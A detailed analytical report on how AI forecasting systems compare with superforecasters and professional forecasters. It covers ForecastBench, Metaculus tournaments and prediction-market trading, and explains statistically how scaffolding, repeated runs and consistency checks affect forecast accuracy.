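For market questions, the adjustment partly addresses this complaint, because it compares each side with the market prices of its own time. The superforecasters beat 2024 prices by 0.017, and Cassi's system beat 2026 prices by 0.022. This comparison is fair if the market was about equally hard to beat in both years. It understates Cassi's result if prices have become more accurate since 2024, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. A bigger problem is that only 57 questions have resolved, so the 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market runs from 0.002 to 0.035, and Cassi's 0.022 is well within it.

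Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is only partly right, since they spent about half of the nine days in a group stage. But the company normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, combines their forecasts by more elaborate methods than a median and lets them update as news arrives. Given how much teamwork helped in the intelligence tournament, such a group would probably have scored better. AI has therefore matched a short survey of superforecasters, whose accuracy may be some way below the best that people can achieve. The leading AI systems also combine several forecasts (xAI's entry averaged eight), so both sides benefited from averaging.

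Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which some superforecasters raised a different doubt, that with many AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. This is a good reason not to make much of Cassi's small lead on market questions. It is a weaker objection to parity, because systems from three separate companies came close to the human score at the same time and the best AI system was still level with it in September.

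### Are the questions too easy to look up?

The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many of them are "dataset questions in market clothing". Its examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

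Past temperatures provide a good base rate, but they don't settle whether a new record is coming, and the superforecasters were free to look things up too. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for parity on these questions. However, it makes assuming parity risky on the questions that Good Judgment's clients ask, which may have no comparable data.

The company's argument is stronger for dataset questions. The superforecasters were new to these questions in 2024, but AI developers have since been able to study the templates and sources and prepare for them. Good Judgment calls this an open-book exam. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026, which would make them less familiar to the AI systems.

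### Copying the market price

A system that can see the market price can score well by repeating it. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was doing almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, then compares it with the price and has a language model reconsider if the two differ a lot. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01.

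The superforecasters could also see the prices, and at least one wrote that the current price was "about right". Copying prices therefore doesn't give machines an unfair advantage over people, but it makes it unclear how much information either group adds beyond the price.

Dominus calculated the index a forecaster would get by copying the price the institute supplied, and called it the copier line. In August 2026 it was 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below it. The institute's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, still lower than if they had simply copied it.

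Dominus then tested 527 forecasters who each had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each forecaster, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions and calculated the average adjusted score in each sample. If almost all of these averages fell on the same side of zero, the difference from the market was unlikely to be luck.

Running 527 such tests creates a problem of multiple comparisons. If all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 13 of them would still appear to beat it at the usual 2.5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method corrects for this by listing the p-values from smallest to largest and setting a stricter limit near the top of the list. The limit for the kth smallest is

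0.05 × k/527

The method accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was the smallest among forecasters who did better than the market, but it would have passed only if at least 43 forecasters had p-values that low. The superforecasters had the next smallest, 0.017, and nobody else in that group was below 0.035. After the correction, none of the 527 forecasters reliably beat the market, and 442 were reliably worse.

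This is a demanding test. The adjusted score uses the market price on the day of the deadline, but the institute showed forecasters a price from ten days earlier. The older price scored 0.0843 on average and the newer one a better 0.0767, so a forecaster could improve on the price it was given and still fail. Many of the 527 were weak models that nobody expected to beat a market, and testing them made the limit stricter for the rest.

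Dominus argues that it is fair to judge Cassi and the superforecasters by their uncorrected p-values, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark since 2024. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had done well on largely the same questions, so it may have been chosen partly because it was lucky.

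Other tests also suggest that most AI systems add little to the market price. Murphy compared three of the leading systems of April 2026 with a baseline that used no AI, only the market price for market questions and a historical frequency for dataset questions. None of the three was significantly better overall. Murphy's own system significantly beat the baseline, by 3.4 index points, but its statistically clear gains were on dataset questions, and it made its forecasts after the events, with safeguards against leakage. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a live test of five general-purpose models given search results, all five were significantly worse than the market. The best scored 0.208 on the last forecast for each question, against the market's 0.176.

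Superforecasters may still be better than AI systems at improving on market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the company Vaticinus Research, analysed 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the price as leading language models did. The human figure comes from a single round, and specialised systems such as Cassi's may do better than the models alone. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system relied heavily on market trackers and only matched the market on US interest rate decisions. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on those decisions, but there are only about eight a year.

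### Accuracy at longer horizons

Parity so far applies mainly to short horizons. The version of Cassi's system that Dominus analysed is dated 10 May 2026. If it first made forecasts then, only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions had come due by the July report. The superforecasters' one-year forecasts came due in July 2025, but their three-year forecasts are not due until July 2027 and their longest until 2034.

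The scores that Karger and colleagues published for 2024 combine horizons from 7 to 180 days, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Another benchmark, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), tracks language models and prediction markets as events approach. Both generally became more accurate as information arrived. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market overtook them close to the event because traders reacted faster to news. AI systems may therefore compare better with people at longer lead times than in the last hours before an event.

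*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids waiting for real events by using a simulated world that advances in turns. Models read reports on the world's state at turn 60 and forecast what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The average Brier score of nine models, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, with a peak of 0.287 in between. All nine answered questions about the current state almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports.

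The scores above 0.25 are worse than always forecasting 50% would earn, so irreducible uncertainty cannot fully explain them. At least part of the error came from forecasts that were more confident than the evidence justified, and better calibration could remove that part. But a simulated world may become unpredictable faster or slower than the real one. Models that did well in the simulated world also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation was only 0.43.

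### What parity implies about a limit

AI systems' parity with superforecasters is consistent both with AI levelling off near the best humans and with it continuing to improve past them. In August, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he expected the next year or two to settle the disagreement. The September scores imply that irreducible uncertainty averages no more than about 0.097 on the benchmark's adjusted scale. Like the intelligence tournament's scores, they give no lower bound.

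The matching scores are weak evidence of a real limit, because people and machines both started from market prices and may share the market's mistakes. The AI systems were also still improving. Their gap to the superforecasters shrank by 0.019 between October 2025 and September 2026, faster than the earlier trend of 0.016 a year, although some of the narrowing came from opening the leaderboard to specialised systems.

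Forecasters can gain little on about half of the market questions, because the market prices are already within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are calibrated, their expected Brier score is at most 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95), so even perfect foresight could lower it by no more than that. Since the market's average score is about 0.077, the other half must average at least 0.106. Most of the possible improvement is on these less settled questions, where Dominus found that forecasters already do best relative to the market.

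AI may have more room to improve on questions that the leaderboard leaves out. Karger and colleagues also asked models about pairs of events, such as whether both or neither would happen. The best model scored 0.130. Superforecasters did better, at 0.076, even when the researchers assumed that the two events were independent. The July comparison leaves out these pairs, as well as conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them around late 2025, and that experts there still thought AI was behind top superforecasters in November 2026.

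If the best systems keep improving by 0.016 a year on the standard questions, by autumn 2027 they will lead the superforecasters by about as much as they trailed in March 2026. If their scores stop improving for a year while the underlying models get much better at other tasks, that will be the first real sign of a limit on this benchmark.

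## Metaculus tournaments and trading: AI systems in live competition

ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The people are Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform and pays to forecast. They are a different group from the superforecasters.

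### How FutureEval compares people and bots

Metaculus began these contests in 2024 and offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes for their forecasting systems, or bots (Metaculus, 2026). *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether the US government would still be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May.

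Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from the bots' list. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see what the Pros had said. This design avoids two problems that Good Judgment sees in ForecastBench, that the human forecasts are old and that the people worked largely alone.

Metaculus mainly compares the Pros as a team with a team of ten bots. It picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Picking them on the shared questions would partly select bots that had been lucky on those questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

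The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots say 60% and the Pros 50%, the bots gain 18 points if the event happens and lose 22 if it doesn't. Unlike the Brier score, this score has no upper limit. A team that gives 1% to something that happens, when its rival gave 10%, loses 230 points, so a few confident mistakes can decide a season.

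### From a clear human lead to a near tie

The table gives the bot team's average score per question. The last interval follows from the p-value that Metaculus published.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
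| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%. Wilson reported the summer result on 1 December 2026 with a p-value of 0.935, which is far from statistically significant.

The summer score is the closest so far, but it is less precise than the spring score. Combining the two, with more weight on spring, gives a score of about −1 and an interval from −4 to 2. The Pros' large 2025 lead has therefore gone, though either side could still be slightly ahead. Metaculus has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up suddenly or gradually.

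In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, there would have been only about a 1% chance of a split that uneven. The Pros' average lead was still small because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on the rest, but those groups are too small to rely on.

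In the summer, four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. This ranking adds up points instead of averaging them, so it favours forecasters who answer every question. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average among the top 20 but ranked 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Choosing bots carefully for a team also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

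In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. It made this projection by extrapolating the scores of general-purpose models that all use the same simple prompt, so the specialised bots' near tie in 2026 doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

### How many questions it takes to separate close rivals

About a hundred questions a season was enough to show that the Pros were well ahead in 2025, but it is far too few to show which of two close rivals is better. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.005 lower than another's. On any single question the difference between their scores could be much larger and go either way. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.15. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a typical error of

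0.15/√n

At the usual 5% level, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times this error. Setting 1.96 × 0.15/√n equal to 0.005 gives

n = (1.96 × 0.15/0.005)² ≈ 3,457

The two forecasters therefore need about 3,500 questions for a gap of 0.005 to reach the threshold. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take nearly 12 years. Even then, the better forecaster would have about an even chance of a significant result, because the measured gap would fall below 0.005 by chance half of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would require about twice as many questions.

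| True gap in Brier score | Questions for a gap of that size to be significant | Questions for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 220 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,800 |
| 0.005 | 3,500 | 7,100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. With 99 questions, the smallest significant gap is about 0.03, which is more than the 0.026 by which superforecasters led the best AI system in ForecastBench's first round. The standard deviation of 0.15 is only an illustration, and comparing forecasters who nearly always agree would take fewer questions. But questions that share a cause, such as those about crude oil and petrol prices or about state results in an election, partly repeat each other, so more are needed.

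FutureEval's figures imply that Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions for a gap as small as the summer's 0.26 points to be significant. An AI system could therefore become slightly better than the best people years before a tournament of this size could confirm it. A large lead would be obvious within a season, as the Pros' lead was in 2025.

### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the edition that ended on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

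The Cup's rules are very different from FutureEval's. Anyone can enter, and hundreds of people and bots do. Over four months, they answer about fifty questions, such as what a barrel of Brent crude will cost, and can revise their answers as news arrives. Entrants earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for the longest time. This rewards speed and persistence as well as accuracy. A bot can check every question every day, which few people with jobs would do for a share of $5,000 in prizes.

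A high rank can be misleading because many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was in the lower half of that group.

With fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, luck strongly influences who wins. By the formula above, two entrants' Brier scores would have to differ by about 0.04 for the gap to be statistically significant, even before allowing for the winner being the best of hundreds. Alexander compared the spring Cup's top ten with the summer standings in July. Only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring list were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in Telling the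 Future that such placings are more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head contests.

Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot, and told the Hindustan Times that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to develop. It beat the systems of four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems at the time, which makes it less likely that the win was luck. In a survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament, development time had almost no correlation with score (0.08), so much of the skill probably comes from language models that anyone can rent.

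### What scaffolding adds

Developers can still improve a language model's forecasts with scaffolding, a program that directs the model's research, runs it several times and combines the answers. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The estimate of about nine months comes from dividing the advantage of scaffolding by the rate at which models improve. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat the same kind of model without it by 5 to 11 points per question. These are peer scores, which measure how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants on the same questions. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the advantage equals about 6 to 12 months of improvement, and nine is the midpoint.

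This probably overstates the benefit for a typical developer, because the five bots were the winners and some of their lead would have been luck. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the gain also depends on starting with the right model, since prompting cannot make a weaker model match the best. Measuring the gain in months also makes it depend on how fast models improve. If they improved at half the speed, the same scaffolding would be worth 18 months without being any better.

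Scaffolding became more valuable during 2025. Until the middle of that year, a leading model with one simple prompt could finish near the top of Metaculus's bot tournaments, and one placed second of 96. The best such bot placed 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Several people in the field told Alexander in July that nine months was by then too low an estimate of the specialised systems' lead over general-purpose models. In November, however, Astral Codex Ten estimated that lead at only about six months. The estimates are too rough to show whether the lead is growing or shrinking, but they all suggest that general-purpose models reach the same accuracy within about a year.

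### Trading profits as evidence

Prediction markets offer another live test, since a forecaster who is better than the market should be able to profit by trading on it. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a roughly 60% chance. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the US market Kalshi. According to the Hindustan Times, this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the September Cup, had made 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000.

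Summer's money grew about 55,000-fold. A trader with no advantage, betting at fair prices, has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, because otherwise the average trader would come out ahead. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users. If a million of them had repeatedly staked everything, up to about 18 could have matched Summer's return by luck. But few people bet like that, and few people build AI forecasting systems. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them had been this lucky, so Summer probably had an advantage.

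The advantage in accuracy may have been small, however, because a slight advantage can produce a large profit over many bets. Suppose a trader keeps finding contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 55% chance of paying out. The best long-run strategy is to stake 10% of the money each time, which increases it by about 0.5% per bet on average. Ignoring fees, about 2,200 such bets in a row, or roughly ten a day for seven months, would turn $35 into $1.9 million. On those contracts, the trader's expected Brier score would be only 0.0025 better than the market's. Alexander argues that a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, whereas an AI system can bet on hundreds a week.

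FutureSearch's 6% is much weaker evidence because it covers about three months and could be the result of a few large bets. The company also told Alexander that it had beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on overall market movements. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck.

Both companies have products to sell. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and a story about trading profits is likely to appeal to them. A company whose system lost money has little reason to tell a journalist, so the published cases are probably better than average.

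Public trading contests reveal losses as well as gains. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, which ran four competitions in which eight leading models each had $10,000 to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, so reports from winners alone would have suggested 11 successes, but the median model made money in only two.

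These contests don't refute the Kalshi results. The contests used general-purpose models, mostly without the scaffolding that a forecasting company would add, and shares in large technology companies are probably much less likely to be mispriced than an obscure Kalshi contract. Some of the losses also came from trading too often or taking positions of the wrong size, mistakes that an accurate forecaster can also make.

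### Why an advantage over the market shrinks

A trader's profit depends on how wrong the price is and how much money other people will stake at that price. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* gives two examples. The company's AI put the chance that OpenAI would have a top-ranked model that year at 85%, when the market price implied 59%, and FutureSearch could bet $4,167. Its largest disagreement with the market, 39 percentage points, was about the number of SpaceX launches, but it could bet only $60 because almost nobody was offering to trade. With so little staked, even an excellent SpaceX forecast could hardly affect the portfolio's return.

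Trading also corrects the price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and its contract costs 50 cents. The first trader to notice expects to make 10 cents on each contract, but that trader's buying pushes the price up. Once it reaches 59 cents, a second trader with an equally accurate forecast expects to make only 1 cent, and fees may take all of that. The two forecasts have the same Brier score, but the first earns at least ten times as much per contract.

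Summer's success may already be hard to repeat for this reason. Alexander asked the founder behind the $35 story whether the money would grow by the same factor in another seven months. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon.

A trader can choose which prices to bet against. Dominus found no forecaster on ForecastBench that reliably beat the market, but forecasters there must answer every question. A system that matches the market on most questions could still make money if it can recognise the few prices that are badly wrong.

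Profits measure an advantage over other traders at a particular time, so they could fall to zero while AI forecasts were still improving. The accuracy of market prices would be more informative. If AI traders are adding information, prices should get better Brier scores on comparable questions, even as trading becomes less profitable.

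## Inside AI forecasting systems: what extra computing buys

A developer with more computing power can let a forecasting system search longer, reason longer or answer the same question many times. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which significantly beat a baseline without AI on past ForecastBench questions, does all three. Kevin Murphy, who built it, removed its parts one at a time and published the effect on its accuracy. By his figures, one run on one question costs about 12 cents, so a developer could easily afford a hundred runs if a hundred were much better than five.

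### Following a question through the system

The system runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page, fetching a table of figures or submitting an answer. It also updates a written "belief state", which consists of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model writes down each new probability with its reasons, rather than calculating it from the previous one with Bayes' rule, as the system's name might suggest.

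One test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. In one run, the model started at 50%. It dropped to 5% after its first search suggested that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time. It rose to 65% after it found Trump's order and saw that Google Maps had already changed its label. Several more searches didn't change the forecast. At the ninth step, it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed images instead of Google's maps. It estimated that such sites take one to three years to update, and submitted 28%. The correct answer was no.

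The system made five independent runs on this question, and only one caught the point about the images. The system averaged the five forecasts, so that run got a fifth of the weight. The Brier score of an averaged forecast cannot be worse than the mean score of the individual runs, but here it was worse than the best run's score.

The last stage is calibration. The system fits a curve that converts its raw probabilities into how often such events happened, with a separate adjustment for each source of questions. This improved its scores on past questions, but the fitting data included the same questions at other dates, and Murphy warns that the gain may not carry over to new questions.

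For market questions, the system can also show the model the market price at the start. This is simpler than Cassi's method of looking at the price afterwards, but it gives all five runs the same starting point, which probably makes their mistakes more similar.

### What each part contributes

Murphy tested versions of the system on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The versions below made five runs each, without market prices, supplied base rates or calibration. Scores are on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

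| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.9 | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | 74.3 | 37.0 | 55.7 |
| No data tools | 75.3 | 30.3 | 52.8 |
| Cheaper model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 63.3 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| No web search | 55.9 | 35.2 | 45.6 |
| No belief state | 60.2 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| All searches at once | 72.5 | 5.9 | 39.2 |

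The overall scores have a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the first few rows are hard to rank. Longer reasoning produced no measurable improvement. Removing the belief state, the model's running summary of the evidence, hurt performance at least as much as removing web search. This is surprising because the summary contains only facts the model has already read. Apparently the model often fails to combine the evidence it has, and writing the summary helps.

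Search helped mainly on market questions, and the data tools helped only on dataset questions. The version with the worst overall score sent all its queries at once and then reasoned about the results, instead of using each result to choose the next query. It did worse than the full system only on dataset questions and about as well on market questions, so the evidence for step-by-step searching is limited to dataset questions.

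In an April 2026 paper, Murphy put the loss at 5.1 points for the belief state and 3.4 for search, on an index based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. That index rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% differs from the outcome by 0.30 on average, while the correct forecast of 70% differs by 0.42. Murphy has since replaced the index with the Brier Index that ForecastBench uses.

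On some questions nothing helped. For stock prices, the full system scored 49.6 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. For temperatures at French weather stations, the system uses a simple count instead of the language model. From about 14 years of records, it takes the roughly 270 days within ten days of the target calendar date and counts how many were warmer than the threshold. This method scored 59.1, compared with 51.0 for Cassi's system on the same questions.

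### Reconciling runs that disagree

The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, can keep a discovery made in only one run from being lost in the average (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, *AIA Forecaster*, 2025). Ten agents research a question separately, each choosing its own searches. A supervisor, also a language model, reads their reasoning, lists the points on which they disagree and runs new searches to settle them. On the WorldAtlas question, the supervisor could have checked how the site makes its maps. Its answer replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change.

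The system then moves the result further from 50% by multiplying its log odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67%. Alur and colleagues found that language models make forecasts too close to 50%, often giving about 60% to events that should get 85%.

On 498 past ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten runs 0.1140. Extremising the average lowered the score to 0.1076. The supervisor's contribution is less certain. In a separate comparison it scored 0.1125, somewhat better than the plain average, while a supervisor that could not search did worse than the average, at 0.1168. But the full system's published score is also 0.1076, the same as extremising the plain average, so the supervisor may have added little to the final result. Murphy tried a similar approach and found it inferior to a simple mean.

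Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on those 498 questions, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025 to rule out leakage from later information. They used prediction markets that were still open and hid the prices from the system.

| Live test | With search | Without search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 markets that soon closed (Brier score) | 0.100 | 0.361 | 0.111 |
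| 1,750 open markets (squared gap from the price) | 0.052 | 0.091 | – |

With only 64 resolved markets, the small lead over the market price is not statistically significant. The second row measures agreement with the market, which is a rough substitute for accuracy. But search clearly helped. Without it, the system did much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%, probably because it relied confidently on outdated knowledge.

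The system lost its lead on a larger set of 1,610 past forecasts about 322 heavily traded markets, where it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). A mixture of about one third AI forecast and two thirds market price scored 0.106, so the AI forecast contained some information that the price did not.

Search helped much less on ForecastBench than in the live test, improving the score of the uncorrected average from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Switching to the better of two search services improved the score by about 0.004, and letting agents choose follow-up queries instead of using three fixed in advance improved it by about 0.003. Each change helped nearly as much as increasing the number of runs from one to ten.

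### Why repeated runs soon stop helping

Suppose each run's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The average of N runs contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by N². Its variance is therefore

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

More runs shrink only the second term. The first comes from mistakes the runs share, such as trusting the same misleading article.

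| Runs | Variance left if ρ = 0.3 | if ρ = 0.6 | if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 37% | 64% | 91% |
| No limit | 30% | 60% | 90% |

If the correlation between runs is 0.6, averaging ten of them cuts the variance by 36%, and no number of runs would cut it by more than 40%. Averaging just two runs with a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by 35%.

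The AIA Forecaster would gain little from more than ten runs. Going from one run to ten improved its Brier score by 0.0042. The part of the error that extra runs can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, so ten runs should have removed nine tenths of it. An unlimited number would bring the score to about 0.1135, only 0.0005 better than ten runs. On the heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that performance improved sharply up to five runs and modestly from five to fifteen. Murphy's system improved in much the same way, scoring 63.6 on market questions with one run, 68.8 with three and 70.9 with five.

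### Making the runs less alike

Using several different models can lower the correlation, but they may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between language models. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. These figures may be too pessimistic, because researchers usually have to measure errors against outcomes rather than the true chance, which they cannot observe. An unlikely event then increases every forecaster's measured error, so even two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors.

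In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, looked for the best way to divide five runs among five models. They compared 101 possible teams on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots. The best team had two runs from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but dropping it and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by 1.7 points on the 0-to-100 scale used for Murphy's system. Dropping either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Luck could have played a large part in picking the best of so many teams on so few questions, and Aitchison and colleagues trust the ranking of the models' contributions more than the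 size of those contributions.

They explain the result with an identity for squared error. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average score of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. For example, if two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The variance of their forecasts is 0.01, so the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

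*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that the identity does not show that more disagreement always helps, because disagreement and individual error change together. If the two models had said 50% and 90%, the variance would have been 0.04, but their average score would have worsened to 0.13 and the combined forecast would still have scored 0.09. Independent errors do help. In the same study, a program trained to combine models' forecasts gave each model a weight that had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were, and almost none with its accuracy.

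Runs can also differ in the evidence they read. On the WorldAtlas question, the best run had no better model than the others, but it found one fact about the site's maps that they missed. Giving each run different sources would make such finds more common, though each run may be less accurate if it sees fewer sources. Another option is to break up the question differently, by asking about related events instead of repeating the original.

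### Checking forecasts against the rules of probability

Related questions also provide a check on the forecasts. A candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5 points than by at least 1, and the chances of any full set of alternatives, such as an event and its opposite, must add up to 100%. A system that answers each question separately can easily break these rules. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a system based on GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites separately, and the sum of its two answers typically missed 100% by roughly 22 percentage points. De Neufville wrote in Telling the Future that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but a model can still break that rule when neither run sees the other's answer.

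The simplest way to repair inconsistent forecasts is to move them to the nearest consistent set. If a system gives an event 80% and its opposite 40%, subtracting 10 points from each gives 70% and 30%. Suppose the event's true chance is 80%. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02 because the forecast for the opposite was 20 points too high, but the forecast for the event is now 10 points too low. For consistency rules like these, the repair never increases the total squared distance from the true chances, though it can worsen the one forecast that somebody needs.

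Yuan and colleagues tried to identify which forecast was at fault. For each question, one language model wrote a group of related questions, and the forecasting system answered them all. A second, smaller model then read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts. The researchers had trained this model on earlier ForecastBench questions to be accurate and consistent. They compared it with other methods on 1,587 later questions.

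| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the adding-up rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten repeated runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

Both methods that achieved perfect consistency were less accurate than repeating the question ten times, and one was less accurate than using no method at all. The trained model did best, but when Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning and gave it only the questions and numbers, its gain fell to 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from evidence the system found while answering the related questions, and only a little from the rules or from familiarity with the benchmark. This is the best evidence so far that asking different questions is a better use of computing than repeating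 the same one.

The comparison also included the kind of calibration that Murphy and Alur and colleagues use. This calibration corrects for hedging, so it helps only if the model still hedges, and here it made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

Consistency is a weak test because many wrong forecasts pass it. A forecaster can consistently give an event and its opposite 50% each without knowing anything about either. Election simulations produce consistent probabilities, but one still gave Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Finding an inconsistency is more informative, because at least one of the forecasts must be wrong and a system can look for the mistake before anyone knows the outcome.

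### Base rates at every step

De Neufville argues that AI forecasters are fast enough to use base rates where people rely on judgment. He used to put more weight on judgment, the sense of how things tend to go that people gain from experience. He now believes people often use it as a shortcut because the proper analysis would take them too long. Preseen's agent, for example, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

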